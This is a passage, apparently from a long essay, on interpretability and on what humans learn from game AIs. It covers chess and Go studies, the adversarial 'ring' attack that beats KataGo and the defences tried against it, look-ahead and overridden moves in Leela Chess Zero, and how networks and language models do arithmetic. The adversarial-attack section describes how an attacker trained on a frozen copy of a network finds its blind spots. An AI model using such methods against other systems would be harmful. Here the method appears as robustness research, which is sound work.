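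| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The preprint gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. Either way, the total rose from a quarter of the puzzles to almost half. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for results this mixed. Even with the larger error, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

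The lack of a comparison group is a bigger worry than chance. No group solved both rounds without studying AlphaZero's lines, or after studying lines from unrelated concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answers would be strange, and looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players this strong search for such moves anyway. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

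### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers far more data, because players have trained with programs like AlphaGo for years. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies that linked exposure to AI with better moves and more new moves, but also with players converging on fewer patterns. Professional openings changed quickly after AlphaGo and then stabilised.

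Cerioli and colleagues measured how much the unsettled parts of a Go board depend on each other. They used KataGo, a strong Go program, to predict who would end up owning each point. Then they repeatedly added a stone at random and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas changed together. They linked each pair, more strongly if the two changed together and were close to each other. The *tension* of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which measures how strongly a disturbance can spread along the links. Four groups have a tension of 1 if they form two separate pairs with links of strength 1, and a tension of 3 if all four are linked to each other at that strength.

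In professional Go games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly steady until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Players since 2016 leave more of the board unresolved than their predecessors, almost as much as the program Leela Zero. High tension alone doesn't indicate skill, because random play produces even more of it, and beginners produce more than masters by starting fights they can't coordinate.

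AlphaGo can't have caused a rise that began eight years before its match with Lee. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise followed early search-based programs such as Crazy Stone, but professionals had little reason to imitate programs much weaker than themselves. AI influence is a much more plausible explanation for the peak right after 2016. AI probably strengthened a trend that had already begun for other reasons.

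### New ideas or memorised moves

Backgammon players could adopt splitting by memorising one choice for three rolls. But TD-Gammon also changed how they judged positions. In the final of a 1988 tournament, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon later rated a different play higher, which advanced two rear pieces to a defensive post that experts had considered inferior. Its simulations valued this play at nearly a tenth of a point more than Sylvester's. Experts concluded that the post was generally better than they had thought, and they could apply this to positions that no program had analysed.

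Fan Hui said that playing AlphaGo had made him a better player and shown him things he had not seen before. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reports that his world ranking rose from 633 to around 300 by March 2016. This is one player's experience, and he may have improved for other reasons.

In Go generally, the evidence is mixed. Openings have changed fast and converged on fewer patterns, as one would expect if players were memorising a program's moves. But tension is highest in the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat and memory helps less. Simple imitation of where programs place stones doesn't explain the increase either. Modern professionals play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones than players did before 2016, while a mixed group of tournament programs does the opposite.

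Still, a player can reach a complicated middlegame from a memorised opening without having learned how to handle it. Human error rates in balanced positions rise steadily through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the tournament programs' rates stay low. The grandmaster study comes closer to separating ideas from memory because its final puzzles were new to the players, but it had only four players.

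## Blind spots and overridden calculations in game-playing networks

KataGo, the Go program used for the tension measurements in the previous section, is far stronger than any human player in ordinary games, but it loses most of its games against an opponent that amateurs beat easily. Understanding how it loses requires a few more rules of Go.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, which removes all its stones. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so four enemy stones capture it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both in one turn. When two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the one that runs out of liberties first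 usually dies.

### A ring of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by self-play, but the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random weights, so the researchers matched it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

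The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the attacker the game. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker. This one lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a later version of KataGo could still have saved its ring on move 210. It lost the ring on move 217 and went on to lose the game by 128.5 points.

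| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best people at 4,096 search steps. Ten million steps can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The win rate against KataGo at ten million steps comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Still, more search clearly helps but doesn't solve the problem.

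Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the attacker is still a poor Go player. Adam Gleave told Scientific American that he and his colleagues had beaten their attackers "fairly easily". Amateurs can beat the attacker even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

Humans can also use the method without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used rings to beat several more top Go programs.

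A program can be this strong and this fragile because self-play training improves its average result against opponents like itself. If *W*(*o*) is its win rate against an opponent *o*, the two quantities are

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_o[W(o)], \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_o W(o).$$

Suppose, to invent a number, that a mistake about rings decides one self-play game in 100,000. Correcting it would raise the network's average win rate by a thousandth of a percentage point, so training does little to correct it. But an opponent who can create a ring in every game would win every game by exploiting the mistake.

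### What KataGo gets wrong

Wang and colleagues looked for the mistake inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels differed sharply. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern anywhere on the board. A version of KataGo trained on ring positions also differed from the original in those channels. These comparisons narrow down where the mistake arises, but they do not show what the channels compute or why the result is wrong.

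KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. A network could, for example, estimate a group's liberties by passing a running count from each stone to the next. This would count each liberty once along a line of stones, but in a ring the count would return to its starting point and add the same liberties again, making a group close to capture look safe. Nobody has shown that KataGo does this. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum, Wu wrote that several programs shared "the same misgeneralization" about which groups live and die. Another player asked how he could know that without reverse-engineering the networks.

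The objection is fair as far as the mechanism goes, but the games alone establish a weaker claim that matters more for prediction. A beginner learns that a group without liberties comes off the board, and that rule covers rings without extra teaching. KataGo judges groups in some way that agrees with the rule almost everywhere but fails on many rings, so it would have been wrong to infer from its strength that it had the beginner's concept.

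### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu responded to the attack by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The new networks learned to beat the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, training a new attacker against each. All figures below are for 65,536 search steps per move.

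| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice from hand-picked positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different network design | 78% |

In the first defence, training against one ring helped little against others. A new attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 search steps. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that it won 27% at 65,536. Wu added positions from those games to the training. Another attacker then beat the May 2024 network more than half the time, using a bigger, more oblong ring.

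For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo with a little search lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. It still lost 42% to the last attacker, which it had not trained against. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 steps of search but only 4% at 4,096. So the defence did mean that attacks needed more computing power. The attackers still won with rings, which differed in details such as the size of the small group inside. To people these differences are subtle, and no ring is much harder to defend against than another.

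The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo was a convolutional network, like most of the image networks described earlier, and a design built on local patterns might have trouble following a group all the way round. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can draw directly on any other. With enough search it reached the level of top professionals, but rings beat it too, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Double-counting is still a possible explanation, since a transformer could learn the same faulty method, and so is self-play, in which rings seldom come up.

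Wu favours a version of the last explanation. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, he points out that rings can vary in size, in the eyes and liberties of every group involved, in whether they contain another ring, and in other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Self-play covers ordinary capturing races fairly well, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over to rings. Each attacker finds one or two of the many flaws and has no reason to look for more.

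One attacker found a flaw unrelated to rings. Go's superko rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The attacker set up a shape in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture, because recapturing would have repeated a position. Wu found that the network's outputs stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force. The choice of rule makes no difference in well over 99% of positions, and similar shapes are usually harmless in real games. The attack won 91% of games at 512 steps but did much worse against deeper search, since the mistake is only two or three moves long.

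KataGo released its first transformers in July 2026 and adopted them for its main training run in late August. They are stronger than the old networks. Nobody seems to have published a ring attack on them yet, but the earlier transformer's losses give little reason to think that the new design alone will protect them.

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's leading player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, in each game. The Go teacher Nate Morse, discussing the match with Lantz in *Go Lives* (2026), thought that Shin had calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of the resulting positions was better. His view reverses the usual picture of what computers are good at. Players still collect positions, usually very complicated ones, in which KataGo misjudges life and death,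 so that its developers can train it on them.

### Looking ahead without search

Judgement and calculation may overlap inside a network. A network that evaluates a position in a single pass could be recognising familiar patterns or working through some of the moves to come. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of the latter in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a strong chess program built on AlphaZero's methods. They switched off its tree search and studied the policy network alone, which still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

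Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and parts called attention heads copy information between squares. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes the knight, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate on the third move (counting each player's turn as a move). A network that looks ahead should have information about h4, and use it, before it chooses the knight move.

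The first test was activation patching, the method that Li and colleagues used on shuffled objects. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and overwrote the numbers for one square with those from the altered position. Overwriting the square of the third move at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, a drop that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves had obvious or predicted roles. Among the other 61 squares, overwriting even the most important one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

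The second test followed the information from square to square. For each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, an attention head has a weight that sets how much it copies from one square to the other. In one head in layer 12, the weight from the third move's square to the first move's square was often the largest. Setting that weight to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero had much less effect. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook can move between. Blocking the relevant heads from using the third move's square, so that Leela couldn't compute, for example, what the rook would attack from h4, cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

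For the third test, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move from Leela's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

The interventions show that Leela uses the information on the third move's square, which the probe alone could not show. They aren't evidence of a full search like Deep Blue's, because they follow only one line of play, and the researchers chose puzzles that are hard to solve by general rules.

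Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still detect the seventh, but with low accuracy. He also tested Leela on 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions. Disrupting the third move of one solution often made Leela more likely to start the other, as expected if it weighed both. Cruz says his evidence can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A learned pattern that links a sacrifice on g6 with a rook check on h4 would produce some of the same results.

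### Winning moves that the network drops

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of positions in which Leela works out the winning line but doesn't play the first move of that line.

The researchers used the logit lens, a method that shows what a network would answer if it stopped early. Each layer adds its contribution to the numbers for every square. To read Leela's preference after layer 9, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the part of the network that chooses moves. The preferences made sense as chess. Early layers favoured greedy captures, later layers favoured checks, and playing strength rose from a rating of about 1,080 after layer 10 to about 2,270 at the end.

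In 8,648 hard puzzles, a middle layer of Leela's network ranked the winning move first, but the final output ranked another move higher. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*. They counted a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played. Leela could therefore follow the winning line after someone had started it.

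Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. Selecting hard puzzles favours sacrifices, which could explain that figure. But in a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. The right move was usually a check or a capture, but Leela chose a quiet move 68.3% of the time. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move Leela chose.

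Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's three tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether the look-ahead had failed and a middle layer had found the right move by luck. The look-ahead was working, though the effects were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the single weight in layer 12 did more damage than cutting the other 4,095 together. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move was still ranked first just before the network's last processing step.

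To find out what the late layers preferred instead, the researchers took measures such as king safety from Stockfish, as McGrath and colleagues had done for AlphaZero. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a measure *c* on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here *π<sub>ℓ</sub>*(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives move *m*, *s* is the current position, and *s<sub>m</sub>* is the position after move *m*. If a sacrifice lowers king safety by 0.4 and a quiet move raises it by 0.2, a layer that gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% scores −0.28, and one that gives them 10% and 90% scores +0.14. In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the late layers shifted towards protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

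The researchers then countered this shift by adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's activity at layer 13. They chose the numbers to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set, it raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, while random changes of the same size had much less effect.

That is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures. But the same push also led Leela to solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier answer to restore. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so part of the gain may come from making Leela more aggressive overall. The 71.7% therefore probably overstates how often the push only removes an obstacle to a finished calculation.

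Leela's policy learns to match the results of tree search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. The training objective would therefore have favored the right move in these positions, but they probably never came up in training. The network's caution works well in ordinary games but was wrong for these puzzles. With its search switched on, Leela can recover the forgotten puzzles, though it needs more search than if its first guess came from the second-to-last layer. On puzzles that Leela already solves, the last layer makes the search more efficient.

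Leela sometimes represents a short forced win but doesn't play it, which someone who had read only the look-ahead studies might not have expected. The studies were correct about the calculation, but another part of the network overrode it. Finding an algorithm in a network therefore doesn't show how much the algorithm affects the output when other parts of the network support a different answer. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles with such forgotten solutions in several versions of Leela but tested the cause in only one.

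### One network at different skill levels

The parts of a network that matter can also change with the input. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes a chess rating as an input and plays like a person of that strength, using the same weights at every level.

In this September 2026 study, Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score for a given move changed. He summarised the results as an average depth:

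$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell},$$

where *m<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the total change from removing the heads in layer *ℓ*. If layer 2 accounts for 60% of the effect and layer 5 for the rest, the depth is 3.2.

As he raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, the depth increased at every step. In the eight-layer network, it rose by 0.88 of a layer for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and by a little over half a layer for forks by other pieces. One early head kept roughly the same influence throughout, while two later heads grew to account for 30% of the total effect on knight forks. Blunders also came to depend on deeper layers, even though the network plays them less often at higher ratings, so greater confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain the shift.

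Litman compares this with evidence that human experts plan further ahead than beginners. The comparison is loose, because a deeper layer doesn't necessarily represent a later move. The study is more useful as a warning about explanations like Jenner's, because knowing which heads are important at a rating of 700 would be a poor guide to the same network, in the same position, at 2500.

### People have blind spots too

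People also fall for traps, or calculate a sacrifice and then play safe. Wu notes that capturing races are hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives, and strong players tend to overlook moves like AlphaZero's queen retreat in the previous section. The ring attack was also an uneven contest, because the attacker could play a frozen KataGo as often as it liked, whereas a human professional would get tired and start to learn. If someone could play a professional that way, they might well find a trick that works every time.

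People have blind spots too, but KataGo's differs from theirs because it covers something that amateurs see and is harder to repair. An experienced player can easily tell a novice how to avoid losing a ring. KataGo was trained on ring positions for more than a year and then lost to rings of a slightly different shape.

Leela's cautious choices look more human, but only in part. A human player may reject a sacrifice because its consequences are unclear, but would play a forced checkmate after working it out. Of the hard puzzles that Leela forgot, 45.6% end in forced checkmate, and in about half of those the mate takes only two of the player's own moves.

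## How networks do arithmetic

Addition is simple enough that researchers can try to write out everything a network does to solve it, while game-playing networks are too complicated for that. Schools also teach a standard method for addition, so researchers can compare a network's steps with a person's.

Researchers started with *modular addition*, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Hours on a clock work this way, with 12 as the fixed number. A three-hour meeting that begins at 10 ends at 1, because 10 plus 3 is 13, and 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

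### Learning long after memorising

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on tasks of this kind. They found that a network could get every training example right, keep failing at new ones for a long time, and then suddenly start getting the new ones right too. They called this *grokking*.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that added numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Around the 10,000th pass through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Someone who tested it at the 5,000th pass might have concluded that it had memorised a table and would never learn to add.

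### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's procedure from its weights. It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle. It then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

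$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

This amounts to turning through the first angle and then through the second. Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less, though sometimes only slightly less. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn of 113. The network therefore uses five circles at once, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

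The network learned these waves itself, unlike the waves in the formula for remainders on division by 3, which Wu and colleagues supplied. To check that the network used them, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of its output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse. Keeping only those five lowered its loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had only been adding noise.

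Once the researchers knew the final procedure, they could look for it earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, the rotation procedure gradually took over on the training pairs, while the loss on unseen pairs hardly moved. The network then dropped its memorised answers, and its test results jumped. The cause seems to be *weight decay*, a part of training that constantly pulls every weight towards zero. This favours the rotation procedure, which needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, these networks never grokked. The researchers had no way to predict when the sudden improvement would come, even though the change that led to it was gradual.

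### The pizza procedure

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar small networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them used a procedure other than rotation. They called the rotation procedure the clock and the new one the pizza.

A pizza network also places numbers on circles, but instead of adding the angles it takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two points:

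$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here *E<sub>a</sub>* is the point for *a*. On a clock, measuring clockwise from 12, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint is close to the centre, at 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which slice of the pizza contains the midpoint.

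The method works less well when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the exact centre, even though their sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but a nearly opposite pair has a midpoint near the centre, so the method gives the right answer only a weak score. The distance between the two numbers doesn't affect the clock procedure.

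Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the networks apart. In one network, they had fixed the attention so that it always weighted the two inputs the same way. When they isolated one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula explained 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with that circle alone and 91.4% with three circles, because pairs of inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention behaved like a clock and got every sum right with three circles.

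The difference probably arises because the clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. When the researchers varied attention strength and network width, the network switched sharply from one procedure to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure in parallel, and others didn't use circles at all.

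*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes, as its title indicates, that one algorithm covers such networks at a more abstract level. This may well be right, since the clock and pizza algorithms both turn numbers into angles and combine them. But neither a description general enough to fit both nor the discovery of circles inside a network would show which pairs of numbers are hard for a given network.

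### Numbers on a helix

These networks learned only modular addition, whereas a language model picks up ordinary addition while learning to predict the next token in text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

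The researchers found that the models' internal activity for a number *a* closely followed nine quantities: *a* itself, and a sine and cosine for each of four circles:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The period *T* is how far one has to count before returning to the same point on the circle. The period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the period of 10 tracks the last digit. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so the researchers gave the whole arrangement that name.

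They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on the helix. While GPT-J worked on a problem with a different first number, they replaced the activity for that number with what the helix formula gives for *a*, and measured how much the score rose for the answer that would be correct with *a*. For comparison, they repeated the test with the real activity for *a*, with the nine directions that captured most of the activity's variation, and with a polynomial with nine terms.

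| Task | Real activity | Nine main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| Remainder of *a* divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix restored most of the effect of the real activity and did better than the nine main directions. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the helix doesn't work merely because it is flexible. On the last three tasks the helix did worse than the nine main directions, and on division it did no better than the polynomial, so the models must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out. The helix also fits poorly across the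 boundary at 100, where GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the end of the sum, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the total, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock procedure. But they could not find the step where GPT-J multiplies sines and cosines, so the evidence for the clock is weaker than in Nanda's small network. The helix for the total also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. They acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods working together.

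### 36 + 59

A child taught the usual method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95.

On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 goes round three times and stops at 216°, and 59 stops at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, or the digit 5. On the circle of period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. They add up to 342°, which is 95. On the circle of period 5, the total returns to the start, so the answer is a multiple of 5. On the circle of period 2, the total is odd. The network carries nothing from one circle to another and can work on them in any order.

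The circle of period 100 would be enough if the network could read it perfectly, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would make the network mix them up. On the circle of period 2, they are on opposite sides. If each circle scores an answer by the cosine of its angle from the total, and all four count equally, 95 scores 4 and 94 scores about 1.1.

Between 0 and 100, the closest competitors by score are further from 95. The number 85 agrees with 95 on the three small circles and scores 3.8. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so that mistake wouldn't reveal which procedure someone had used. The number 195 scores 4 because it agrees with 95 on all four circles. To rule it out, the network needs the straight part of the helix, which records roughly how big the number is.

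Training does not always lead to circles. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that the result depended on how the software divided numbers into tokens. If an answer spanned several tokens, the model had to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and circles appeared. If the whole answer was one token, several strategies worked, and which one a model learned depended on the method used to update its weights.

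### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons, the units inside a layer, in GPT-J, Pythia and two Llama models. It found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the models' arithmetic. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one became active for subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raised the scores of the right answer, 158, and of nearby numbers. Other neurons responded when the first number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder when divided by a given number.

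The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". On this account, a model does arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, rather than by memorising the answers or learning a general method. Each rule adds a little support for certain answers, and the right answer usually gets the most.

To test this, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on sums that fitted the type's rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other sums. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to the same sum did far more damage than switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Sums that the model got wrong had, on average, more applicable rules than sums it got right, but the rules gave the right answer slightly less support in total, so they were present but too weak or unreliable.

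Both accounts can be right about the same network, even though their titles seem to conflict. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the pattern across many neurons, while Nikankin and colleagues describe individual neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a narrow rule, but its responses also form a wave of period 2. Similarly, the responses of a neuron for results that end in 5 form a wave of period 10.

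Researchers still disagree about how much the circles explain. Nikankin and colleagues regard them as one part of a more complicated mechanism. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the important neurons in GPT-J with versions calculated from their formula, the model kept roughly 75% of its original performance, which leaves some room for rules that don't fit any circle. But Nikankin and colleagues came up with their types of rule by looking at the neurons, and a person looking at one neuron at a time could easily miss how a group works together.

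### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study from the neural network research company Goodfire, shows such a group at work. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle. Given that finding and Nanda's network, one would expect Llama to answer by moving halfway round the circle.

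Llama instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, Llama tended to answer 14. Across all the month questions they tried, the copied activity produced the expected number more than 60% of the time and never produced a month. That figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, as one would expect if the circles were clear but the record of overall size was not. Questions whose answer was March produced different numbers depending on whether the sum was 3 or 15, so Llama had not yet converted the sum to a month.

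The same machinery adds days, hours and plain numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that training favours such reuse because a network has a limited number of weights. Most of the computation takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off cut Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other neurons instead left accuracy at 86%.

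The neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For questions about the time, one neuron in the period-5 cluster responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add is 1 more than a multiple of 5. On its own, this neuron follows the kind of narrow rule Nikankin and colleagues described. But the cluster's combined outputs add up to an arrow that points to the correct place on the period-5 circle. In this model, at least, the bag of rules and the circles are largely the same mechanism.

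The procedure also explains some of Llama's mistakes. Llama answered 82% of month questions correctly when the gap was a year or less, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December and Llama had to convert a number above 12 to a month. Someone counting through the months on their fingers would be slow over a long gap, but wouldn't find December harder to pass than any other month. When Llama got a question wrong, copying its activity into an addition problem still gave the correct sum 63% of the time. For twenty months after October, that sum is 30. Leela's middle layers similarly contained winning moves that it didn't choose in its final output.

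Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February. To change Llama's answers by adjusting the circles directly, they had to make the adjustments about ten times stronger than the natural activity, so other parts of the network probably contribute to the answer too.

### Carrying the one

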